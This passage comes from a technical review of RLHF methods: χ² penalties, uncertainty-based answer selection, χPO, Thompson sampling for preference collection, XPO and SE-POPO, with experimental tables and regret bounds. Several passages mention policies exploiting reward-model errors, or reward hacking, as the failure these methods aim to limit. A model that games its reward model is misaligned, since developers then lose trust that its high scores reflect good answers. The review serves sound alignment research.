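| Reference probability | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 125 |
| 0.0001% | 6.2 | 125,000 |

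Under a KL penalty, the best policy can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under a χ² penalty, the limit is R/β + 1. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21, so rejection sampling from the KL optimum could take an impractical number of samples.

In the three-answer example at β = 0.05, the KL optimum gives the overrated answer 35% of the time, compared with 1.4% for χ². This comparison is a little unfair to KL, because the same β gives a weaker penalty under KL. When each method uses its best setting, the good answer's share is 94% with KL, 95% with best-of-N and 98.8% with χ².

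A χ² penalty would also block the extreme policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed for heavy-tailed errors. The policy with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats has a χ² divergence of about 5 million.

### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used several language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. For each question they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew subsets from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample from Mistral 7B, with 8,192 samples available:

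| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, χ² rule | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, χ² rule | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

The χ² rule clearly helped with the weakest reward model, for which best-of-N was worse than taking one sample. With the two largest reward models, plain best-of-N did as well as the χ² rule or better. It led by 10.5 points with ARMO-RM on GSM8K, far more than the standard errors of about 1.8. On the one GSM8K question the team examined closely, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-N with enough samples would always get that question right.

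Most differences between the methods were small compared with the noise when the other language models were used. Another test, on open-ended chat prompts judged by GPT-4o mini, was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

The comparison also gave the χ² rule an advantage, because the team reported that rule's results at the best β for each case but left best-of-N at 8,192 samples. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N was about as accurate. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring, for which their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. Grading whole proofs might show a larger benefit from the χ² rule, but they did not test that.

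The losses to best-of-N are partly due to the values of β tested. With a small enough β, only the highest-scoring sample exceeds λ, and the fallback returns the same sample, so the rule becomes best-of-N. A wide enough search over β should therefore never do worse than best-of-N. In practice, the rule makes a poor choice of N less harmful but requires choosing β.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

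The χ² rule multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same score by the same factor, even if one is excellent and the other is a reward hack. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this makes the rule too conservative. They instead subtract a separate uncertainty estimate from each answer's score.

Their estimate comes from a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. Its predictions tend to be worse on unfamiliar responses, so they treat a large prediction error as high uncertainty. Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels. Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus that encourages an agent to explore.

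Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus uncertainty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Lowest uncertainty | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

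Ignoring the reward model's score worked best on two of the three tasks and nearly best on the third. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing typical answers, and little of it from the reward model. In one printed example, the answer the reward model scored highest was long and wrong and lacked the required final line, so the predictor may partly be responding to format.

The choice of features mattered. When the small network predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%. A larger predictor fitted the reward model's features more closely but did slightly worse than a small one, apparently because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

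The main experiments don't include the χ² rule, so they can't show that it is too conservative. The earlier ARMO-RM result is better evidence for that. It also suggests where this method needs testing, since best-of-N was already failing with the OASST reward model.

### χ²-preference optimisation

The χ² penalty had appeared in training before anyone used it to select answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add it to DPO. Let z be the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). DPO treats β log z as a response's implied reward. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), uses β(z + log z) instead:

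loss = −log σ(β(z⁺ + log z⁺) − β(z⁻ + log z⁻))

The z comes from the χ² penalty and the log z from a KL penalty. With the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, where the formula for the implied reward fails. The KL term prevents this. The method also limits the difference inside σ to a fixed range.

Raising z from 100 to 200 adds 0.7β to a response's implied reward under DPO, but 100.7β under χPO. A modest reward gap can therefore lead to a large rise in probability under DPO but not under χPO.

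In the paper's example of this effect, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 0.5%, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The remaining response is worthless. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears. The learner then can't tell from the data which of the two is better and may guess wrong.

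If it does, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 gives the rare bad response 60% of the time and the safe one 40%. The χPO optimum gives the bad response 3% of the time and the safe one 93%. Even at its best β, about 0.22, DPO gives the safe response only 83% of the time.

With n comparisons, χPO's shortfall from any chosen policy is at most proportional to √(C/n) if β is set suitably for that policy. C measures only how well the data covers the chosen policy, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on coverage of the worst-covered policy it might learn. The χPO result assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The paper proves that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for preferences that don't follow a reward function.

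Huang and colleagues then compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each win rate averages three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
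| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. DPO deteriorated much faster than χPO with longer training or a smaller β. Part of this gap comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO's penalty is stronger and kept the policy much closer to the reference. The two methods' best results are almost the same, so the experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but not that it writes better summaries when both are well tuned.

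## Choosing comparisons by Thompson sampling

Penalties and cautious selection rules steer a policy away from responses whose rewards are uncertain. If people can still label responses, there is a reason to seek out the uncertain ones, because those labels give the reward model new information. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from choosing comparisons this way, but they could choose only from pairs of existing summaries. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla and colleagues chose from 100 new responses to each prompt. Their best rule needed about a tenth as many labels as choosing pairs at random.

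### Comparisons as a dueling bandit

Collecting comparisons online is a contextual dueling bandit problem, with one round for each prompt. Regret measures how far the two responses that the learner picks fall short of the best response, y★. With Bradley-Terry rewards, the regret of one round is

regret = r(x, y★) − (r(x, y) + r(x, y′)) / 2

This is zero only if both responses are as good as the best one.

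*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that developers can have. A company that shows pairs of answers to its users, as ChatGPT sometimes does, wants low total regret, because users have to read both answers. A company that pays raters cares only about the final model, so it can show them poor responses if the labels are informative. Bandit researchers call the first goal "explore and exploit" and the second "best arm identification".

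Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a standard method for the first goal. The learner keeps a range of reward functions that fit the evidence so far, draws one at random, and takes the action that is best under it. The probability of choosing an action then equals the probability, given the evidence, that the action is the best.

*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre et al., 2024) describes a simple case in which a program chooses single actions instead of pairs. For each user comment, it decides whether to publish. Publishing a toxic comment brings a large penalty, while withholding a comment brings the same neutral reward whether or not it is toxic. A greedy program that wrongly predicts that some harmless kind of comment is toxic will never publish one, so it will never get the feedback that would correct the error.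 Thompson sampling occasionally draws a reward function under which such comments are harmless, and publishes one. On a toxic-comment task, Thompson sampling had lower regret than the greedy rule, whether the uncertainty came from dropout, a Laplace approximation or an epinet.

### A hundred candidates for each prompt

That task has only a few possible actions, whereas a prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues made the choice manageable by sampling candidates first. Each round of their experiment went as follows:

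1. The program drew 32 prompts from a set of requests for help that Anthropic had published.
2. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt.
3. A selection rule picked two of the 100.
4. A simulated rater chose between them.
5. The reward model trained on the comparisons from the latest 100 rounds, 3,200 in all.

The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a far larger model than Nano, and fitted to human comparisons. Its preferences matched human choices on about 75% of held-out comparisons. It sampled each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

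The learner's own reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units on top of Gemini Nano. Rules that needed an uncertainty estimate used an ensemble of ten. Larger ensembles gave little further improvement.

The team did not change Gemini Nano. To measure progress, they took 2,048 new prompts, used the reward model to choose the best of 100 responses to each, and used the simulated rater to compare the chosen response with a single ordinary response from Nano. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the chosen response. Choosing the best of 100 responses let the team avoid running reinforcement learning and tuning it separately for each rule.

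### Four ways to pick a pair

The team compared four selection rules:

- **Passive exploration:** sample two different responses from the language model.
- **Boltzmann exploration:** score all 100 candidates with a single reward network, then draw two of them, each with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). A large temperature τ makes this the same as passive exploration. A small one nearly always picks the two highest scores, and small values worked best.
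- **Infomax:** draw 30 times from the ensemble. For each draw and each of the 4,950 possible pairs, compute the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. Pick the pair for which this probability varies most.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** draw one network from the ensemble and take its highest-scoring response. Draw again until a network has a different favourite, and take that too. After 30 failed attempts, pick the other response at random.

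Suppose there are four candidates, and the ensemble contains two reward functions:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Second reward function | 1.5 | 2.0 | −3 | −1 |

Both functions rate A and B far above C and D, but they order the responses within each pair differently. The probability that a person prefers A to B is 62% under one function and 38% under the other, a variance of 0.03. For C against D, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, a variance of 0.29. No other pair has a variance above 0.003. Infomax therefore selects C and D for comparison, although best-of-N would return neither of them. Double Thompson sampling selects the top response under each function, so it compares A with B, which determines which response to return.

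If the first function is the true one, asking about A and B has a regret of 0.25, and asking about C and D has a regret of 4. The higher regret would bother users but not paid raters.

Boltzmann exploration would also pick A and B here, since they have the highest average scores. The two methods differ if there is a fifth candidate, E, which the first function scores 2.5 and the second 0. E's average of 1.25 is below the 1.75 of A and B, so at τ = 0.1, a network that had learned the average scores would include E in only about 1% of its comparisons. Double Thompson sampling would always compare E with B, because the first function scores E highest and the second scores B highest. If E is the best response, Boltzmann exploration will be slow to discover it.

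### Fewer labels for the same win rate

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates, averaged over five runs. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that used a single network, but it needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind.

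Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept choosing pairs whose labels were informative but didn't help to find good responses, as with C and D. It probably led early on because the networks had been trained on few labels. At that stage, a label on any pair changes weights that affect the scores of all responses, so the most uncertain pair is a good one to ask about. Once the networks score good responses above bad ones, the remaining task is to rank the good ones.

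Some of the advantage over Boltzmann exploration may come from averaging ten networks when picking the best of 100, instead of relying on one. That can't be the whole explanation, since infomax also had ten networks.

The team also reported the history of one prompt with two candidate responses. The simulated rater preferred the first response 57.5% of the time, but both methods at some point during training predicted that the second was better. Double Thompson sampling's range of uncertainty still included the possibility that the first was better, and it eventually corrected the mistake, while Boltzmann exploration did not. This illustrates the mechanism, but it is only one prompt, and the rater's preference was close to even.

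The tenfold reduction in labels depends on where along the learning curves one measures it. All the curves appear to level off, and near a plateau a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues also argue that the reduction grows with the amount of feedback. They plot the number of comparisons each rule needed against the number double Thompson sampling needed, and describe the curves as concave. A concave curve from the origin would mean that the ratio between the two shrinks as feedback grows, so they presumably mean that the curves bend upwards. They admit that the plots are not conclusive. They hope that billions of comparisons would bring a reduction of several orders of magnitude, which is a long extrapolation from tens of thousands.

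The uncertainty estimates came from the same kind of ensemble whose joint predictions beat a single network's. The team tested those joint predictions on batches made by drawing two questions and repeatedly picking one of the two. Batches of randomly chosen questions would have been a weak test, because the answers to unrelated questions are nearly independent.

### What the simulation leaves out

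The simulated rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which the reward model also assumes. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, one model both labels the comparisons and evaluates the results. Real raters could also find the chosen comparisons harder. Double Thompson sampling tends to show them two good answers, and people may be slower and less consistent when the difference is small.

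Double Thompson sampling needs fewer labels than passive exploration but more computation. Passive exploration generates two responses for each comparison, so 30,000 comparisons take 60,000 responses. Double Thompson sampling generates 100 for each comparison, so 3,000 comparisons take 300,000 responses. This is usually worthwhile with human raters, because their labels cost much more than text from a small model.

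A frozen language model also limits how much the choice of questions can help. If Gemini Nano writes an excellent kind of answer once in 10,000 samples, it will be among the 100 candidates for about 1% of prompts. Better questions help the reward model recognise such an answer but don't make Nano produce it more often. The reward model was limited too, because training changed only the small networks and not the features they received from Nano.

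The experiment treated every response in isolation. In a conversation, a clarifying question may be a poor answer but lead to a better one later, and discovering this requires exploration over several turns. The program also could not choose its prompts. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) extends the dueling bandit so that the learner also chooses the prompts and can avoid using labels on those it already handles well.

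### Training the policy as well

Liu and colleagues removed the limit of the frozen language model. Their method, SEA, trains the policy after every batch of comparisons and draws the next candidates from the updated policy. (The group behind the 2024 experiment later trained the policy too, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.) For each prompt, SEA does the following:

1. Sample 20 responses from the current policy.
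2. Draw one of 20 small reward networks and take its favourite among those responses.
3. Pick an opponent for it. For live users, this is the favourite of another network, as in double Thompson sampling. For paid raters, it is the response whose chance of beating the favourite varies most across the networks.
4. Get a label, then update the reward networks and the policy.

The opponent chosen for paid raters only has to be a response that some networks predict will win and others predict will lose, even if no network ranks it first.

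The policy learns by DPO or a similar method. After the first 1,000 comparisons, about 30% of its training labels come from randomly drawn reward networks instead of the rater. These labels push the policy towards responses that at least one network scores highly, so the next set of candidates contains more of them. Using a different network each time makes it hard for the policy to exploit any single one, but the policy can still exploit an error that all 20 share.

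Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and up to 50,000 comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter reward model rated the summaries. SEA beat both offline training and online training with passive exploration at every model size, whether it used DPO, IPO or SLiC. With DPO, it needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons to reach the same win rate. It also did best when GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, although those results were noisier.

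The team also reproduced active preference learning, which Oh and colleagues found no better than choosing pairs at random in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Active preference learning saved many comparisons with the smallest policy but almost none with the largest. Oh and colleagues suspect that a capable model's own samples are already varied enough to learn from. SEA's advantage at 6.9 billion parameters is evidence against this as a general explanation, though it comes from a single dataset and older models.

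In a further test with the smallest policy, Liu and colleagues compared versions of SEA with different components. Actively choosing comparisons helped, and adding the free labels helped further. A version that kept the language model frozen and relied on best-of-N, as in the 2024 experiment, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

They then compared three rules for picking pairs. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training, and picking the most uncertain pair gave the worst, as one would expect. When the team judged the final policy instead, double Thompson sampling gave the slowest improvement and the rule for paid raters gave the fastest. This reverses the earlier ranking of infomax and double Thompson sampling.

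The two experiments benefit from different kinds of comparisons. Best-of-100 requires a reward model that can rank the top few candidates, and double Thompson sampling selects comparisons among those candidates. DPO learns from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response, and Liu and colleagues suggest that two equally good responses give it only a small gradient.

### Good answers and useful pairs

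*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this explanation. For each prompt, 30 open models generated responses, and an ensemble of small reward networks picked two for a language model to judge. The researchers used the resulting datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows percentage-point gains over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 tests reward models.

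| Rule for picking pairs | After DPO | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Infomax | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +12.7 | +31.2 |

The team treats differences below 0.8 points after DPO, and below 2 points on RewardBench 2, as noise. By this standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling were both clearly worse than random pairs for DPO. For training a reward model, infomax did about as well as random pairs, and double Thompson sampling did worse.

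The team devised double reversed Thompson sampling, which pairs the best response under one sampled reward function with the worst under another. With the four candidates above, it could select A and C. Both reward functions give A at least a 95% chance of winning, so the label provides almost no information about the reward, but it gives DPO a clear example of what to write and what to avoid.

Double Thompson sampling found good responses in this experiment, as it was designed to, but it paired them with other good responses. These pairs included few bad answers, which probably explains why the reward model trained on them scored low on a benchmark that covers a wide range of quality. The random pairs came from models of very different ability, so many of the pairs had a clear winner. That makes random choice a stronger baseline here than it was with 100 samples from Gemini Nano.

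The ranking also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better, but only with large datasets. However, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a simple rule for asking about uncertain pairs consistently beat existing methods on both reward model accuracy and best-of-N.

### A limit on total regret

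These experiments can't show whether Thompson sampling might fail badly on some other problem, as passive exploration does in Xie and colleagues' worst case. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a limit on its regret when the learner treats each token as an action. In each round, the learner draws a value function that fits the comparisons so far, and the best policy under that function writes one response. The previous round's policy writes the other. After T rounds, the total regret is at most a constant times

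H × √(d × T × c)

where

- H is the maximum number of tokens in a response,
- d is the Bellman eluder dimension, roughly the number of times the learner's predictions can be badly wrong in a new situation after being accurate in all the earlier ones,
- c is a factor that, for well-behaved sets of value functions, grows only with the logarithm of T.

The average regret per round then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so 100 times as many comparisons reduce it to about a tenth. The main steps of the proof are:

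1. Each policy writes responses in two consecutive rounds, so the total regret is at most about twice the shortfall of the new policies.
2. Given the comparisons so far, the sampled value function and the true one have the same probability distribution. On average, the value that the sampled function predicts for its own best policy therefore equals the value of the truly best policy.
3. The shortfall is then, on average, the amount by which the sampled function overrates its own policy. Running that policy produces evidence against the error, and d limits how often a new error of this kind can occur.

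The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the factor c contains the square of κ, which can be very large. This constant is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. Feng and Fu give κ as 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, but the logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so κ is at least 4, and it grows exponentially with the largest possible gap. If a whole response earns between 0 and 1, κ is about 5. But the theorem allows a reward of up to 1 for every token, so κ could be about 485 million for a response of 20 tokens.

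The proof also requires a set of value functions large enough to include every mixture that could arise during learning. Feng and Fu show that this requirement is not a problem when values are linear in known features. For a general finite set, they concede that the bound may grow in proportion to T, in which case it doesn't guarantee any learning.

The theorem assumes exact draws from the distribution over value functions and a procedure that finds the best policy under any function drawn. Neither is available for language models. SEA approximates the draws with 20 small networks and the search for the best policy with 20 samples from the current policy, so it can still miss good responses that the current policy rarely generates.

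## Exploring by optimism in preference optimisation

Thompson sampling represents uncertainty with an ensemble and can choose only among responses that the policy already generates. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO; Xie et al., 2024) adds one term to the DPO loss to push the policy itself towards responses that people haven't judged, and it doesn't use an ensemble.

### Why online DPO can stay where it started

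The worst-case result for passive exploration motivated the method. In the worst case, online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the best penalised reward for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

In the proof, a common response A has a reward of ½ and a rare response B has a reward of 1. At β = 0.01, the reference policy produces B about once in 268,000 samples. The learner must choose between only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy, which produces B almost every time.

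Online DPO starts from the reference policy, so the first comparison is almost certainly A against A. The two implied rewards cancel, and the loss is log 2 for any policy. The gradient is therefore zero, so training leaves the policy unchanged and the next pair is sampled from the same policy. The chance that B never appears in 134,000 rounds is about 37%.

Online training normally helps because people judge the current policy's responses and so correct mistaken scores. In this problem, the policy generates no responses with mistaken scores, so the learner learns nothing from new samples. Offline DPO fails for the same reason.

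The two policies have the same loss, and the proof assumes that training selects the reference policy. This assumption is reasonable for gradient training. It also suggests a remedy, which is to break such ties in favour of the policy that might be better.

### One extra term in the loss

Each round of XPO has three steps:

1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the reference policy writes another.
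2. A person chooses between them.
3. The training program fits a new policy to all the comparisons so far by minimising

sum of DPO losses + α × sum of log π(y₀ | x)

Here y₀ stands for the reference policy's responses, and α > 0 sets the strength of exploration. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

The new term gets smaller as the reference policy's responses become less likely, so it moves probability to other responses. In the example with A and B, the DPO part of the loss is the same for the reference policy and the best policy after the first round. The log-probability of A is almost 0 under the reference policy and −37.5 under the best policy, so XPO switches to the best policy at once. After that, nearly every comparison is B against A. B wins 62% of these comparisons, so the labels also favour the best policy.

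If B had instead been half a point worse than A, it would win only 38% of comparisons, and each comparison would add 0.092, on average, to the DPO loss of the policy that writes B, relative to the reference policy. The extra term favours that policy by 37.5α per round. With α = 0.0001, the program would retest B in about 4% of rounds. With α above 0.0025, the extra term would outweigh the average increase in loss from writing B, so in the long run the program would keep writing B although people preferred A. For this reason, the theory uses a small α, which shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

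Offline DPO can also drift towards responses that nobody has compared, which is a fault there because no one checks where the policy ends up. XPO encourages this drift and relies on the next comparisons to correct mistakes. In the published version of their paper, Xie and colleagues mention a concurrent offline method that applies a similar term with the opposite sign, which makes it pessimistic.

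### Why the extra term is optimistic

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is an old principle in reinforcement learning. The learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that its data allow, and either earns a high reward or gets a result that helps to correct the view. Most optimistic methods estimate a reward and add a bonus where the estimate is uncertain. XPO does neither explicitly, so showing that it is optimistic takes some algebra.

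Rearranging the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives, for every response y to a prompt,

V(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π★(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where V(x) is the value of the prompt, the highest penalised reward that any policy can earn on it. If we put the policy under training in place of π★, the right-hand side becomes the value which that policy implies. The reward and the reference probability of a given response are fixed, so lowering π(y | x) raises the implied value. Applied to A in the example, the formula gives 0.5 for the reference policy and 0.5 + 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.875 for the best one. The second figure is correct, because always writing B earns a reward of 1 and costs 0.125 in KL penalty.

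XPO therefore searches for a policy that fits the comparisons and implies a high value, measured relative to the reference policy's responses. This baseline is necessary because comparisons never determine the absolute level of a reward. Without it, a learner could raise the value without limit by adding a constant to every score.

The same identity splits the shortfall of any policy π into two parts:

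shortfall = average over π₀ of (β log π(y | x) − β log π★(y | x)) + (average of e(y) over π − average of e(y) over π₀)

where e(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − r(x, y) is the error in the policy's implied reward. To derive this, we write the best achievable objective as the average of V(x) over the reference policy's responses, subtract the objective that π achieves, then add and subtract the average of β log(π/π₀) over π₀. The extra term in XPO lowers the first part. The DPO loss controls the second part, which compares errors on one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. XPO collects exactly such pairs.

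Xie and colleagues prove their results with each token as an action and, more generally, for any process in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The identity fails for single responses when transitions are random, so the theorem doesn't cover conversations and tool use in which outside replies are unpredictable.

### Coverability and the guarantee

The DPO loss measures errors on responses that earlier policies wrote, while the shortfall depends on errors in what the new policy writes. A guarantee needs some limit on how often new policies can produce text that the earlier comparisons say nothing about. Coverability provides one. It is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ over responses satisfies

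π(y | x) ≤ C × μ(y | x)

for every response and every policy that the learner might consider. The learner doesn't need to know μ. For a single prompt, C equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any of the policies gives to each one.

XPO's guarantee depends on C, whereas passive exploration depends on how well the reference policy covers good responses. In the example with A and B, an even split between the two responses gives a C of about 2. The reference policy covers the same policies very badly, because the best policy makes B about 268,000 times as likely as the reference policy does.

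After T rounds, the best policy that XPO has found falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V_max + R) × exp(2R) × √(C × log|Π| / T)

ignoring further logarithmic factors. R is the range of the reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and V_max is the largest size that β log(π/π₀) reaches for any of them. One of those policies must be the optimum. The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so the exponential wait that defeated online DPO is gone.

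C may not be small for a language model. If the learner considers, for each possible response, a policy that always gives that response, C equals the number of possible responses, about 10⁹⁴ for twenty tokens. The bound is informative only when the policies under consideration are much more alike than these. A more general version of the theorem replaces C with a measure that grows only polynomially with the number of features when values are linear in known features, but this linearity is a strong assumption for a large network.

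The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum of the new loss. The extra term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, so gradient descent may not reach that minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as β approaches zero, when exploration matters most.

### A preliminary experiment

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, included a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had only had supervised training. Training ran for three rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons labelled by a preference model. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks and on school mathematics (GSM8K). The last row is for a model that other researchers trained with DPO on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, which required four times as many responses.

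| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO, best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO led the baseline by about 2 points on each chat benchmark. Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change the chat scores by 3 or 4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

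The set-up also did not match the theory closely. With β at 0.1, ½ exp(1/(8β)) is less than two rounds, so the negative result gave no reason to expect the baseline to get stuck. The current policy generated both responses in each pair, which, according to the paper, can stop the algorithm exploring when β is small. α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. Xie and colleagues left the experiment out of the version they published in 2025, whose focus they describe as purely theoretical.

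In the same week as XPO, two other groups proposed SELM (self-exploring language models) and VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation), which also add an optimistic term to DPO but derive it by treating the whole response as one action. VPO computes its bonus from a separate calibration policy, whereas XPO uses the responses already collected from the reference policy. SELM was published without a bound on the number of comparisons it needs. VPO had a bound, but it applies only to rewards that are linear in known features, and it grows exponentially as β shrinks.

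### When one response is far better than another

The factor exp(2R) in XPO's guarantee is a harmless 7.4 when the reward range R is 1. But the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed grows with exp(4R). If people prefer the best response to the worst 99% of the time, R is at least 4.6 and exp(4R) is about 96 million. Questions with a single correct answer can easily produce preferences this lopsided.

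Xie and colleagues regarded the exponential as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the choice of opponent. Human choices reveal little about a response that wins almost every comparison. To first order,

error in reward ≈ error in preference probability / slope of σ at the reward gap

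and the slope falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

Suppose the reference policy's response has a reward of 0, and two better responses have rewards of 8 and 10. They beat the reference response 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. In 3,000 comparisons each, the first would lose about once and the second probably not at all, so the labels would barely separate them. If the two were compared directly, the response with reward 10 would win 88% of the time. XPO always takes its second response from the reference policy, so once the current policy is much better than the reference policy, it learns little from new labels.

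Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. It works as follows:

1. Use the reference policy as the opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, compare one response from the current policy with one from the opponent, and update the policy with an optimistic version of DPO.
3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and repeat. The number of intervals is R, rounded up.

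SE-POPO also uses a different bonus. XPO rewards a policy for implying a high value, while SE-POPO rewards it for a high predicted probability of beating the opponent. This probability can't exceed 1, and comparisons measure it directly.

The proof considers two cases within an interval. If the current policy's response beats the opponent's by at most 1 point of reward, the slope of the logistic function is not tiny, so the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in the probability of winning, which the algorithm keeps small. If the response wins by more than 1 point, this inequality fails, but the policy has improved by at least a point and makes a better opponent for the next interval. Improvements of that size can happen only about R times.

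The number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε is then proportional to d × R⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the preference model. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and exp(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, which is an odd assumption to combine with the Bradley-Terry model, where they follow a logistic curve. An appendix extends the result to more general models.

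Computing the new bonus requires fresh responses from the policy throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Their experiments use a shortcut that drops the policy's own response from the bonus. What remains is the average of

σ(−β log(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)))

over responses y′ from the opponent. Like XPO's term, this rewards a policy for making certain known responses less likely, but the logistic function limits how much a policy can gain from doing so. They prove that the shortcut changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the theory still applies when β is small enough.

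They compared the method with XPO and ordinary iterative DPO, again over three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward model that supplied the training labels also judged the first two columns of win rates, while AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
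| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column of win rates, but the gaps on the training judge are about 1 point or less, and the table gives no standard errors. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO came first on four, DPO on three and XPO on two. The paper claims a large margin on all benchmarks in its introduction, but its conclusion says that the method matches and sometimes beats the alternatives, which fits these figures better.

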